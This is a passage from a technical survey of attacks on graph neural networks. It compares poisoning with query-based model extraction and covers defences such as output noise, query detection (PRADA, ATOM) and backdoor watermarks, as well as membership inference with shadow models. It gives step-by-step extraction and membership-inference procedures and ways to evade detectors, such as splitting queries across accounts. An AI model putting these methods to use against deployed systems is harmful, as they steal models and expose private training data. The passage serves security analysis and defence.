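A price per query would leave out most of what the attacker needs. In Shen and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker starts with a large collection of nodes from the same dataset as the target's training graph. The target model trains on 20% of the nodes, and the attacker queries it about another 30%. On PubMed, a graph of 19,717 medical papers, the owner has about 3,900 nodes to train on and the attacker has about 5,900. It would be unusual for an outsider to have more data than the owner. However, the attack still worked with far fewer nodes, and on PubMed about 590 queries gave nearly the same accuracy in most cases.

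The attacker also knows the correct class of every node they submit. Shen and colleagues assume this because one part of their surrogate learns to imitate the target's responses, and the other uses the true labels to learn how to turn the result into a class. For scientific papers, labels may be easy to get. For bank accounts, someone has to find out which ones are fraudulent, and those labels are probably the most expensive part of the bank's own dataset.

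An attacker with labelled nodes could also train a surrogate without queries, as in the attack from *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* mentioned earlier. Shen and colleagues compare that attack with their own. On PubMed, the surrogate trained without queries agreed with its target on 81.8% of nodes, while those trained with queries agreed on 89.8% to 92.4%. The queries seem to have helped, but only by around ten percentage points, and the two attacks used different target models and amounts of data.

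Missing edges were less of a problem. An attacker who has features but no edges can guess the edges before sending any queries. On the citation graph Citeseer, with a GAT as the target and embeddings as responses, the surrogate's accuracy was 0.411 with random edges, 0.737 when papers with similar features were joined, and 0.879 with a method that learned a suitable set of edges. That last method also used the true labels, though, so good labels made up for the missing edges.

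Shen and colleagues did not test hard labels, so services that return only these may be harder to copy. Other exploratory attacks need fewer responses. Grosse and colleagues note that most research on membership inference assumes one query per record tested, though the attacker often still needs suitable data for a shadow model.

### Whether the operator stops the queries

Operators tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, and 8.5% set a higher limit. The rest didn't answer.

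Of the 40 model extraction papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey results, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and only five described attacks that needed fewer than 100. An attack with 590 queries, like the smaller one on PubMed, would fit within the limits of about 24% of the systems in the survey, plus some of those that allow between 100 and 1,000. A strict limit would therefore stop many published attacks, but a sizeable minority of operators don't set one.

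Besides limiting queries, an operator can look for suspicious patterns. Shen and colleagues accept that queries might be detected, and suggest that an attacker could copy the model to prepare further attacks without querying the original again. Poisoning might also be detected, since a bank may notice a cluster of new accounts that pay only each other. The bank may also check the identity of every new customer, which would make 667 fake accounts hard to create.

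### What practitioners worry about

In one set of interviews, people in industry named poisoning as their main concern more often than any single type of query attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, asked staff at 28 organisations which attack would affect them most. Ten answers named poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model), four backdoored models, three membership inference and two adversarial examples. The answers total 29, although each organisation was supposed to pick one.

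The question was about harm, and an attack can be very harmful without being easy, so this is weaker evidence against Shen and colleagues than it looks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse, may have influenced the answers. One financial company mentioned it. The ranking also depends on how we group the answers. Poisoning and backdoors together got 14, while stealing, inversion and membership inference, which all extract information, got 13. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so the ranking may reflect which attacks people had heard of.

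Reports of actual incidents might be better evidence. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that evasion and poisoning had both occurred in practice, though ordinary security problems such as botnets and poor access control were a bigger concern. The survey doesn't show that poisoning is more common than extraction or membership inference, because a company can notice when its model starts making mistakes but may never learn that someone has copied it.

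When respondents considered an attack irrelevant to them, the reason was often that how they used or deployed their model made it infeasible. This is probably the most useful finding for GNNs, since it suggests that an attack's practicality depends on the particular deployment rather than the type of attack.

### Attacks with different goals

Poisoning and querying usually achieve different things, so asking which is more practical can be misleading. An attacker who wants to copy a bank's fraud detector has no reason to corrupt it first, so the difficulty of poisoning doesn't matter to them. Someone who wants a fraudulent payment to go through doesn't need to know who was in the training data.

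The comparison makes more sense when both attackers want the model to give a wrong answer. Poisoning can have a lasting effect, because the fault remains until the owner retrains the model on clean data, whereas an evasion attack has to succeed each time. But the attacker can also change the live graph without poisoning or querying the model.

Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, developed an attack of this kind called TANDIS. The attacker doesn't know the model, its task or any labels. They control a limited set of nodes, such as a group of bots, and may add or delete a fixed number of edges among those nodes and the target node. Since a GNN computes its answer from a node's neighbourhood, the attack tries to change that neighbourhood as much as possible. The measure of change is

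$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}$$

where *N* is the set of nodes within *k* edges of the target before the attack and *N′* is the set afterwards. In the A–B–C path, the nodes within two edges of A, counting A itself, are A, B and C. If the attacker deletes the edge between B and C, only A and B remain, and δ is 1 − 2/3, or one third. If they also join A to a new node D, the set becomes A, B and D, and δ rises to one half.

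Finding the best set of changes is computationally infeasible on large graphs, so TANDIS trains a second neural network to predict which edge to change next. Sharma and colleagues report that TANDIS was up to 50% more effective on average than earlier black-box evasion attacks, and over 1,000 times faster. If these results hold outside benchmarks, an attacker who can already add edges to the live graph may have little reason to query the model.

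Some attackers need to both query the model and change its graph. In *Cluster Attack* (2021), the attacker adds fake nodes to a graph, queries the model for its scores on certain nodes, and uses those scores to improve the fake nodes, all within a limited number of queries. The attack is exploratory, but someone who could only query the model could not carry it out.

### More attackers or cheaper attacks

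"More practical" could mean that more people are in a position to try an attack, or that each success costs less. An attack can be more practical in the first sense without being more practical in the second. For example, an attack that costs £10 per attempt and works once in a hundred attempts costs £1,000 per success on average. An attack that costs £500 per attempt and works half the time has the same average cost per success, but far more people can afford to try the first.

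Whether more people can try querying depends on the deployment:

| Deployment | Can an outsider query the model? | Can an outsider add to its training data? |
|---|---|---|
| A chemistry service that predicts properties of molecules its customers submit | Yes | Usually not |
| A bank's fraud detector that retrains on live payments | No, they only see whether a payment goes through | Yes, by opening accounts and sending money |
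| A friend recommender in a social network that retrains on its live graph | Only indirectly, through its recommendations | Yes, by opening accounts and adding friends |
| A hospital's diagnostic model, trained once and used only by staff | No | No |

Shen and colleagues are right about services like the first, because anyone who can pay can query the model, while very few people can reach the laboratory data behind it. They are probably wrong about the bank and the social network, where millions of people can add to the graph and almost none can get a posterior. Their claim is therefore reasonable for the inductive, openly accessible models they study, but not for GNNs in general.

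The claim that querying costs less per success has much less support. Querying is easier to plan than poisoning, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for the owner to retrain the model. But published work on query attacks leaves out the price of labelled data from the right distribution, and poisoning can be cheap too, at $60 for 0.01% of a major image dataset. A fair test would give both attackers the same target model and the same goal of causing a wrong answer, and would count what each spends on data, accounts, queries and computing time.

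## Copying a model from its answers

In model extraction, an attacker queries a target model, records the responses and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. Shen and colleagues distinguish two aims, theft and reconnaissance. A thief, such as a rival bank copying a fraud detector, wants a model that does the target's job, to use or sell without paying for the data and training. An attacker on reconnaissance, such as a fraudster copying the same detector, wants to predict how the target will respond to inputs they haven't sent, including inputs it gets wrong, usually to prepare another attack.

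### Accuracy and fidelity

An attacker who wants to steal a model cares about the surrogate's accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Reconnaissance instead requires fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose a target and a surrogate classify the same ten accounts, and each gets eight right. If they give the same wrong answers on the same two accounts, they agree on all ten. If the target is wrong on accounts 1 and 2 and the surrogate on accounts 3 and 4, they agree only on the other six. The surrogate's accuracy is 80% in both cases, but its fidelity is 100% in the first and 60% in the second.

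With three or more classes, the models can agree on any number of accounts from six to ten. If they have one failure in common, they agree on seven or eight accounts, depending on whether they predict the same wrong class. If they have both failures in common, they agree on eight, nine or ten. With only two classes, there is just one wrong answer for each account, so they agree on six, eight or ten.

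A target with accuracy *a* and a surrogate with accuracy *b* agree on a fraction of the inputs between *a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *b*|. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must therefore agree at least 90% of the time, even if neither is a copy of the other. This is probably one reason accuracy and fidelity rose together so closely in Shen and colleagues' experiments, with correlations between 0.957 and 0.988 for the three target architectures.

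A surrogate can also get a respectable fidelity score despite learning almost nothing. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) trained one surrogate on a target's labels for a randomly generated graph, then tested it on Computer, a graph of computer products in ten classes. The surrogate agreed with the target on 43.3% of the products and classified 41.1% correctly. Its macro F1, which weights every class equally, was only 5.8 out of 100. A model that puts every product in the largest class would get the same scores.

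### From query graph to surrogate

Shen and colleagues' attacker collects the nodes to be queried in a query graph and submits the subgraph around each one. The target model returns an embedding, a posterior or a two-dimensional projection. Each subgraph contains only what is in the query graph, so if one of a node's real neighbours is missing from the query graph, the target computes its response as if that neighbour did not exist.

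The surrogate's first part, which imitates the responses, is a GNN that outputs a vector of the same length as a response. The second, which assigns the classes, is a small ordinary neural network. The attacker trains the first part, freezes it, and then trains the second. Each part has its own loss:

$$L_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \lVert \hat{h}_v - r_v \rVert, \qquad L_P = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \log p_v(c_v)$$

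Here *n* is the number of query nodes, $r_v$ is the target's response for node *v*, and $\hat{h}_v$ is the surrogate's vector for *v*. In the second loss, $c_v$ is the node's true class and $p_v(c_v)$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to that class.

The averaging model from the A–B–C example illustrates the first loss. An attacker who submits the path gets back 4.5, 6 and 7.5. A surrogate that averages only once outputs 3, 6 and 9, so its errors are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, and $L_R$ is 1. A surrogate that averages twice has a loss of zero. The attacker doesn't need to know that the target has two layers, because a surrogate that behaves like a two-layer model fits the responses better.

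The same loss works for all three kinds of response because each is a list of numbers to imitate. It also lets the attacker copy the target with a surrogate that has a different architecture.

Because the second part never uses the target's classes, the surrogate can be right where the target is wrong. Suppose the target labels an account fraudulent when its embedding exceeds 5. It flags B, at 6, and C, at 7.5. If B is honest, an attacker who has copied the embeddings perfectly and knows the true classes will put the cut-off between 6 and 7.5. The surrogate then gets B right, which raises its accuracy and lowers its fidelity.

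When the edges are missing, the method that learns them starts by joining each node to the 24 nodes with the most similar features. It then trains a GNN to classify the nodes and adjusts the edges during training. A second term in the loss controls how dense and how well connected the graph becomes.

Wrong edges do less harm than one might expect, because an inductive target responds to whatever graph it receives. If the attacker wrongly joins A to C, the three accounts form a triangle, and the averaging model returns 6 for each of them. That result is wrong for the real accounts, but it still shows correctly how the model averages, so the surrogate can learn from it. In some tests, the surrogate was more accurate with guessed edges than with real ones. With a GIN target on Citeseer and posteriors as responses, its accuracy was 83.4% with guessed edges and 80.2% with real ones. Shen and colleagues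 suggest this is because real graphs contain noise, whereas their method chooses edges that help with classification.

### How well the copies matched

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six benchmark graphs of scientific papers, physicists who work together and photographic products bought together. GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE each served as target and as surrogate, giving nine pairings for each graph and type of response, and each pairing was run five times.

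On PubMed, the GIN target was right about 92.4% of the test nodes. GraphSAGE surrogates of it scored as follows:

| Response | Numbers per node | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 64 to 256 | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| Posterior | 3 | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Projection | 2 | 82.3% | 84.6% |

A posterior with three numbers was almost as useful for copying the model as an embedding with dozens, while a projection with two was clearly less useful. The length of the response can't explain this. The projection was more likely less useful because a projected point, unlike a posterior, means nothing on its own.

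For models with accuracies of 92.4% and 87.7%, fidelity must be between 80.1% and 95.3%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 82% of the nodes. The measured fidelity of 90.6% is well above that, so the two models tended to fail on the same nodes. Some of that overlap would exist without any copying, because some papers are hard for any model to classify.

The attack did worse on the photographic products, where a GAT target was 95.3% accurate and a surrogate trained on its projections was 72.0% accurate.

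On PubMed, about 590 queries did nearly as well as the full set. When the target was a GraphSAGE model that returned embeddings, increasing the queried nodes from 3% to 27% of the dataset, or by roughly 4,700 queries, raised the surrogate's accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%.

These figures are probably too high. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* that the official code for the experiments drew its test nodes from the whole dataset, so some of them had already appeared in the target's training graph or the attacker's query graph. Those two graphs together hold half of the dataset's nodes, so about half of the test nodes would come from them if the draw were even.

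When Podhajski and colleagues repeated the tests with separate nodes, the GIN target's accuracy on PubMed was 84.4% instead of 92.4%. The attack still worked there. A surrogate trained on embeddings was right 84.6% of the time and agreed with the target on 91.1% of nodes. The attack did less well on ACM, a graph that links papers with shared authors. A surrogate trained on posteriors reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with the 88.6% Shen and colleagues had reported. The target's accuracy was 89.0%.

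Podhajski and colleagues also designed an attack that extracts more information from each response without extra queries. Shen and colleagues' loss pulls a node's vector in the surrogate towards the target's vector for the same node. The new loss also pushes it away from the vectors of other nodes. The surrogate also trains on altered versions of the query graph, such as ones with edges missing, and learns to match the target's response to the original. On ACM with posteriors, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.5%. On Citeseer, the new attack matched the old one with half as many queries, as long as the responses were embeddings or posteriors.

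On PubMed, though, the new method with embeddings raised the surrogate's accuracy to 86.2%, higher than the target's, but lowered its fidelity from 91.1% to 87.9%. The higher accuracy would make the surrogate more useful to someone stealing the model, but the lower fidelity would make it less useful for planning a further attack.

### Fewer queries and poorer responses

The first extraction attacks on GNNs, which predate Shen and colleagues', targeted transductive models. In 2019, DeFazio and Ramesh queried a target with altered versions of the 2-hop subgraphs around its nodes. According to Song and colleagues, they found that surrogates trained on hard labels had even higher fidelity than those trained on posteriors. In 2020, *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* considered attackers who know only some of the features or edges and must fill in the rest.

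Later research tried to reduce what the attacker needs. In 2024, Zhuang and colleagues removed the need for real data by training a generator network to invent graphs, which the attacker submits to the model over many rounds. CEGA chooses its queries more carefully, selecting nodes over several rounds by how central they are, how much they differ from one another and how uncertain the model's predictions for them are. Song and colleagues object that CEGA requires the structure of the whole graph, which an outsider wouldn't have.

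The most striking claim about query budgets comes from Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*. Their attacker has a large unlabelled graph, may send only a few queries, and gets only hard labels back. The attack on an inductive target has four steps:

1. Set up a GNN with random weights and leave it untrained.
2. Run the whole graph through it, which gives every node an embedding.
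3. Sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there are queries to spend, and query the node closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the target's labels from those embeddings.

An untrained GNN can still be useful. The averaging model in the A–B–C example has no trained parts either, yet it gives A a lower number than C. Random weights scramble the features without erasing the differences between them, and each layer mixes in the neighbours' features, which helps when neighbours usually belong to the same class. In Physics, a graph of physicists joined by shared papers, Song and colleagues put the share of neighbours with the same class at 91.5%.

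Trained with 100 hard labels from a GraphSAGE target, the surrogate reached 91.2% accuracy on the Physics dataset, compared with 96.0% for the target. Podhajski and colleagues write that the best earlier method needs about 5,000 queries, plus embeddings, to reach similar accuracy.

Their own results make the improvement look much smaller. They also gave Shen and colleagues' method 100 queries, and the same surrogate architecture as their own:

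| Graph | Target's accuracy | Untrained GNN, random queries | Shen and colleagues' method, with embeddings | Untrained GNN, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 76.9% (77.0%) | 77.2% (77.0%) | 82.5% (82.7%) |
| CS | 93.9% | 74.2% (74.5%) | 77.7% (78.7%) | 78.4% (79.2%) |
| Physics | 96.0% | 86.0% (87.8%) | 90.6% (91.6%) | 91.2% (92.7%) |
| Photo | 93.0% | 85.0% (87.8%) | 84.4% (86.3%) | 86.8% (89.8%) |
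| WikiCS | 72.5% | 63.0% (71.4%) | 64.9% (81.0%) | 65.5% (73.6%) |

The last three columns give the surrogate's accuracy, with its fidelity in brackets. On Physics, the older method reached 90.6% with the same 100 queries, so the new one gained 0.6 percentage points. An ordinary GNN, trained from start to finish on 100 randomly chosen nodes, reached 89.9%, so the Physics model seems easy to copy. With the architectures Shen and colleagues originally used, their method scored between 86.9% and 88.0% on 100 queries, so part of the gap comes from the choice of surrogate.

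The new attack's main advantage is that it does about as well with hard labels as the older method does with embeddings. Choosing the queries also helped on every graph, especially Reddit and Physics. Spreading them across the clusters makes the attacker less likely to miss a whole class.

When Podhajski and colleagues limited the attack that uses invented graphs to 100 query nodes, its surrogate scored 55.5% on Physics. The attack normally uses 25,000 nodes (100 graphs of 250 nodes each), so it needs no real graph data but requires far more queries.

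An untrained GNN works less well on the small citation graphs used as transductive benchmarks. On these graphs, Podhajski and colleagues first train it without labels to predict hidden parts of the graph. With ten queries to a GAT target on Cora, the surrogate was 64.3% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the target.

### When the attacker has few neighbours to submit

Song and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments gave the attacker too much information. In much of the published code, the target computes its responses on the full graph, even when the accompanying paper describes an attacker with limited access. The responses therefore depend on neighbouring nodes that the attacker is not supposed to have.

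In Dagger, the attacker holds 5% of the nodes and only the edges among them. Each query contains a node and the part of its 2-hop subgraph that the attacker holds, which is often very small. The response is a hard label. If the attacker's nodes are a random sample, a node with four neighbours, about the average on Cora, has an 81% chance of having none of them in that sample. On Computer, where the average is about 36, the chance is 16%.

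This harms the attack because the target labels a node less accurately without its neighbours and is more biased towards the common classes. In one experiment on Cora, the target did not assign one of the seven classes to any queried node, so the surrogate had no examples of that class.

Dagger's surrogate first processes each node's own features with an ordinary neural network, then spreads the results along any existing edges, so even an isolated node gets a useful vector. To make up for the missing probabilities, the attack blends the vectors of two nodes with different labels and trains the surrogate to predict a matching blend of the two classes. Finally, it retrains the classifier on equal numbers of nodes from each class that appears.

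Against a GCN target on Cora, Dagger used 135 queries and reached 71.8% accuracy and 73.7% fidelity. An attack adapted from *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* used 686 queries and reached 61.5% accuracy and 64.3% fidelity. On Computer, Dagger reached 87.4% fidelity with 687 queries, while the other attack reached 82.7% with 8,401.

The setting is strict about neighbours and labels, but it lets the attacker query nodes from the target's own training graph. To copy a bank's fraud detector this way, an outsider would need the records of 5% of the bank's customers, and obtaining those would already be a serious data breach.

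### Explanations and foundation models

A service that explains its results would give an attacker more information than any of these responses do. Suppose the owner of the averaging model explains A's result of 4.5 by listing each account's contribution: 0 from A, 2.5 from B and 2 from C. An attacker who knows that B's feature is 6 and C's is 12 can divide to get their weights, 5/12 and 1/6. This one response reveals most of the rule, which the attacker couldn't work out from 4.5 alone because many rules give that result. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) studies this kind of leak in GNNs. An explanation that only names the most important nodes would reveal less.

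*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) extends extraction to models that work across domains. A thief has more to gain from copying one of these than from copying a fraud detector, because the copy could be useful to anyone with a graph and accompanying text, not only to another bank.

### How much comes from the target

The word "stolen" suggests that the surrogate gets its ability from the target. None of the experiments described so far fully tests this, which would require training the same surrogate on the same nodes without the target's responses.

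Such a test matters most for Shen and colleagues' attack, because their attacker starts with more labelled nodes than the target's owner. One of their results hints at how much the labels contribute. On the photographic products, a GIN target was right 85.6% of the time. A surrogate trained on the target's embeddings matched the true labels more often (89.0%) than it matched the target (84.6% fidelity).

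The query-free surrogate on PubMed discussed earlier is the closest thing to a baseline, but its target was transductive, so the comparison with Shen and colleagues' surrogates is only rough.

Podhajski and colleagues also collect evidence from research unrelated to attacks, in which a classifier was trained with true labels on top of an untrained GNN. It was right 93.3% of the time on Reddit and 93.7% on Physics. Training the GNN as well raised these figures only to 94.0% and 95.7%, so an attacker with plenty of labels for such graphs has little reason to query a deployed model.

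The results with 100 queries support the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues' method trains its GNN on the target's embeddings, yet on Reddit its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points higher than that of an untrained GNN that also used random queries, and on Photo it was slightly lower. On Physics and CS, the gains were 4.6 and 3.5 points. So the embeddings sometimes added almost nothing to accuracy, even though they look like the target's most valuable output.

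The attackers in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* and *Dagger* have no true labels, so they use the target to label nodes. Their GNN comes from elsewhere. The target is right 96% of the time on Physics, so 100 of its labels should be nearly as good as 100 true ones. This saves the attacker from having to find out which field each of 100 physicists works in, which may take a day or two. The same attack could be worth far more for bank accounts, because finding out whether 100 of them are fraudulent takes 100 investigations.

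Evidence of copying is easier to see in errors. When fidelity exceeds the surrogate's accuracy, the difference is the minimum share of nodes on which both models gave the same wrong answer. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, the target is wrong more than a quarter of the time. A surrogate trained on its embeddings had an accuracy of 64.9% and a fidelity of 81.0%, so the two models made the same mistake on at least 16.1% of the articles. For an untrained GNN with random queries, the figure was at least 8.4%. Embeddings were much more useful for reconnaissance than for copying the model, where they hardly helped here.

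Reconnaissance may still be harder than overall fidelity suggests, since a fraudster cares most about the target's borderline cases. Song and colleagues measured fidelity separately on nodes where the target's two highest class probabilities were less than 0.2 apart. For the GCN target on Computer, Dagger's fidelity was 87.4% on all nodes but 60.3% on these. On Cora, it dropped from 73.7% to 32.9%. A small change to such a node could change the target's answer, and the surrogate does not reliably predict what the new answer would be.

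### Returning less, or returning noise

The simplest defence is to return only hard labels and limit the number of queries, but this prevents customers from getting embeddings for their own classifiers. It also protects less than it used to, because 100 labels are now enough to make a fairly good copy of some targets. It probably helps more on hard graphs. On Reddit, even the best attack with 100 queries stayed 12 percentage points below the target.

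Shen and colleagues added random noise to the responses of targets trained on ACM. Noise on the embeddings hardly affected the surrogates' accuracy. Noise on the projections reduced it only when the noise's standard deviation exceeded 7. They conclude that the experiment gives no firm evidence that noise stops the attack.

Two features of the attack probably explain this. Random errors that differ from node to node tend to cancel out when a surrogate fits hundreds of responses at once. The surrogate's second part also learns from the true labels, which the noise doesn't affect. The experiment measured only the surrogates, not how much the noise would affect honest customers.

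Owners who return hard labels can occasionally return a wrong one, since they can't add a little noise to a label. Podhajski and colleagues tested a target that changes 10% of its answers at random. On the Physics dataset, their surrogate's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.0%, and its fidelity from 92.7% to 84.1%.

The drop in fidelity is almost exactly what we would expect if the copy were as good as before. If two models agree on 92.7% of nodes and one of them then changes a tenth of its answers, they agree on about 83%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the noise in the target's answers, not from a worse copy. Honest customers also receive these noisy answers. For them, the target's accuracy falls from 96% to about 86%, which is lower than the copy's.

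### Detecting an attack while it happens

An owner who doesn't want to spoil the responses can look for suspicious queries. PRADA, a detector that predates these GNN attacks, assumes that ordinary queries follow a natural distribution and that an attacker's do not. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who submits invented graphs, but Dagger queries real nodes. In Song and colleagues' test on Cora, Dagger reached 72.5% fidelity against a GCN target with PRADA on and 73.7% without it. PRADA eventually raised an alarm and began corrupting the labels, but Song and colleagues think Dagger had already collected enough clean ones.

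ATOM, a detection method for GNNs from Cheng and colleagues, judges a user by the sequence of their queries. This should help against attacks such as CEGA, where each round of queries depends on the previous one. An attacker who sends 100 queries, one for a node from each cluster, provides less evidence, because the choice of nodes doesn't depend on any response and the queries can be sent in any order. Splitting them across ten accounts would leave only ten queries in each sequence. A detector can be made stricter to catch such attackers, but it would also block more customers with varied interests.

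### Proving ownership afterwards

A watermark is meant to let the owner prove later that a suspect model is a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. The version that Song and colleagues tested, BackdoorWM, plants a backdoor in the target. The owner adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to the features of a few training nodes and gives them all the same label. If a surrogate inherits the backdoor, the owner can query it with the pattern and use the result as evidence of copying.

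Song and colleagues report that Dagger evades this defence, because its surrogates of watermarked targets were about as accurate as its other surrogates. But a watermark isn't meant to make copies less accurate. Testing it requires measuring how often the surrogate returns the chosen label when given the pattern, which they don't report. They also argue that the surrogate inherits the watermark only partially, citing fidelity between about 76% and 99%. However, those figures appear to compare the watermarked target with the original target, so they describe the watermark's effect on the owner's model.

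The mark might still not survive. Dagger's attacker queries only ordinary nodes, so few or none of the answers would show how the target responds to the pattern. A surrogate built on an untrained GNN gets only 100 labels from the target, which makes it even less likely to learn that response.

Watermarking seems to have little effect on accuracy. On the Computer dataset, the watermarked GCN was 89.0% accurate, compared with 90.0% for the original, and on Cora the watermarked models were slightly more accurate. But even if the watermark survives, the owner has to find the copy and be able to query it, which is possible if a competitor sells access to it but not if a fraudster keeps it on their own computer.

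## Finding out whether a node or graph was in the training data

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even if the attacker learns only whether a particular node or graph was in a model's training data.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (Conti, Picek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a GNN trained on a social network of people infected with COVID-19 to study what makes infection more likely. Everyone in the training graph had the disease, so an attacker who can tell members from non-members can compile a list of patients.

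Being left out of the training data can also be sensitive. In *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, Yıldırım and Khosla (2026) imagine a company that trains a model on the employees it has shortlisted for senior leadership. An attacker who finds that an employee was not in the training data learns that the employee was not shortlisted.

When a model classifies whole graphs, each graph is one training example, so the attacker tries to find out whether an entire graph was in the training data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented the first such attacks in *Adapting Membership Inference Attacks to GNN for Graph Classification*. They point out that chemical and biomedical graphs often come from expensive experiments, and that companies treat them as proprietary. A rival who discovers that a certain molecule was in a drug company's training data learns that the company has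 been studying it.

### Who counts as a member

He and colleagues call membership inference against transductive models trivial, because any node that such a model has an answer for was in its training graph. The attack can still do harm. If the COVID-19 model were transductive and open to the public, anyone could find out whether someone was a patient by asking for that person's prediction. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, see little privacy risk in transductive models because the owner typically uses such a model to label its own nodes and keeps control of it.

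A node can also be used in training without having a label, as most of the papers in Cora were when Kipf and Welling trained GCN on it. In the A–B–C example, suppose the bank knows only whether A is fraudulent. Training compares A's result with A's label, and C's feature has a weight of 1/6 in that result, so C influences the trained model even though it has no label.

C's privacy depends on hiding that C is in the graph at all, because everyone in a graph of patients is a patient, labelled or not. But an attacker who looks for signs that the model has memorised a label would probably miss C. Yıldırım and Khosla conclude that membership is ill-defined for transductive models. The node-level experiments described below avoid the problem by using inductive models and labelling every node in the training graph.

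### Learning from a shadow model

Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The attacker trains a shadow model to estimate how much more confident the target is likely to be about its members. He and colleagues' attack has five steps:

1. Collect a shadow dataset of nodes with features, edges and labels, none of them from the target's data, and split the nodes at random into two halves.
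2. Train the shadow model on one half, using only the edges within that half.
3. Query the shadow model about the nodes in both halves. Keep the two largest probabilities from each posterior, in order of size.
4. Train a small neural network, the attack model, to tell from those two numbers whether a node was in the training half.
5. Query the target about the node of interest, and give the two largest probabilities in its response to the attack model.

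Suppose the shadow model's two highest class probabilities are typically 0.97 and 0.02 for its members, and 0.70 and 0.20 for non-members. If the target model returns 0.96 and 0.03 for someone, the attack model will probably classify that person as a member.

### Why the poorer query reveals more

He and colleagues call their two ways of querying a node the 0-hop query (the node by itself) and the 2-hop query (its 2-hop subgraph). The attack was more accurate with the 0-hop query on every graph. These are the results for GraphSAGE targets, on tests where half the nodes were members and guessing would give 50%:

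| Training graph | Attack accuracy, node alone | Attack accuracy, 2-hop subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| Citeseer | 79.1% | 70.0% |
| Cora-full (a larger version of Cora) | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| Lastfm (users of a music service) | 68.6% | 63.7% |

Including a node's neighbours in the query helps an honest customer, because the target classifies the node more accurately, but it makes the attack less accurate. He and colleagues found that both queries recognised about the same share of members, but that the 2-hop query produced more false positives, meaning non-members that the attack called members. They suggest this is because a non-member's subgraph may contain members, which the target has seen before and which make it more confident about the non-member too.

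The data split probably also helped the 0-hop query. The target trained on a random quarter of each dataset, using only the edges within that quarter. A Cora paper with four neighbours had a 32% chance of losing all of them. Many members therefore had no neighbours during training, and a 0-hop query also presents them without neighbours.

Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, compared queries with no edges, queries with all edges, and queries that left out only the edges between members and non-members. The model generally leaked the most membership information in the last case. This fits He and colleagues' explanation, even though it seems to contradict their findings. When a member's neighbours are all members too, the model receives the neighbourhood it was trained on, and no non-member's prediction benefits from a neighbour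 in the training data. However, an attacker could hardly construct such queries without already knowing which nodes were members.

Khosla also trained the attack model on the true membership of 10% to 80% of the nodes, information no outsider would have. She did this to isolate the effect of the edges, so her results show which settings are riskier rather than how well a real attack would work.

An attacker who has a node's 2-hop subgraph can query the model with the node alone and with the subgraph. A combined attack by He and colleagues used both queries and was 82.5% accurate against a GAT target on Citeseer, compared with 79.8% for the node alone and 69.1% for the subgraph.

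The combined attack also worked with quite different shadow data. Against GraphSAGE on Cora, its accuracy was 76.7% with other Cora papers as shadow data, 77.5% with Citeseer and 74.3% with Lastfm. This is possible because the attack model uses only the two largest probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the number or meaning of the classes. Changing the shadow model's architecture also had little effect. On Cora-full, using a GIN shadow model against a GraphSAGE target reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 75.3%.

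### Which nodes are most exposed

He and colleagues found that the attack worked better on models that overfit, meaning that they are much more accurate on their training data than on new data. Overfitting alone makes a simple attack possible. An attacker who knows a node's true class can call it a member whenever the target classifies it correctly. If half the nodes in the test are members, the accuracy of this attack is

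$$\tfrac{1}{2}a_{train} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_{test}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{train} - a_{test})$$

where $a_{train}$ and $a_{test}$ are the target's accuracy on members and non-members. With 2-hop queries to GraphSAGE, the gap between them was 26.1 percentage points on Citeseer and 16.4 on Lastfm, so the simple attack would be right 63% and 58% of the time. He and colleagues' 2-hop attack reached 70.0% and 63.7%. The posteriors therefore added between five and seven points to what an attacker could get from correct and incorrect labels.

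Researchers disagree about whether overfitting is the main cause of membership leakage. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, attribute the leakage mostly to the information in the graph's structure. Khosla's later experiments partly support this. Removing the edges from a query sometimes widened the gap between training and test accuracy while making members harder to identify. A model owner who measures only that gap can therefore misjudge the risk.

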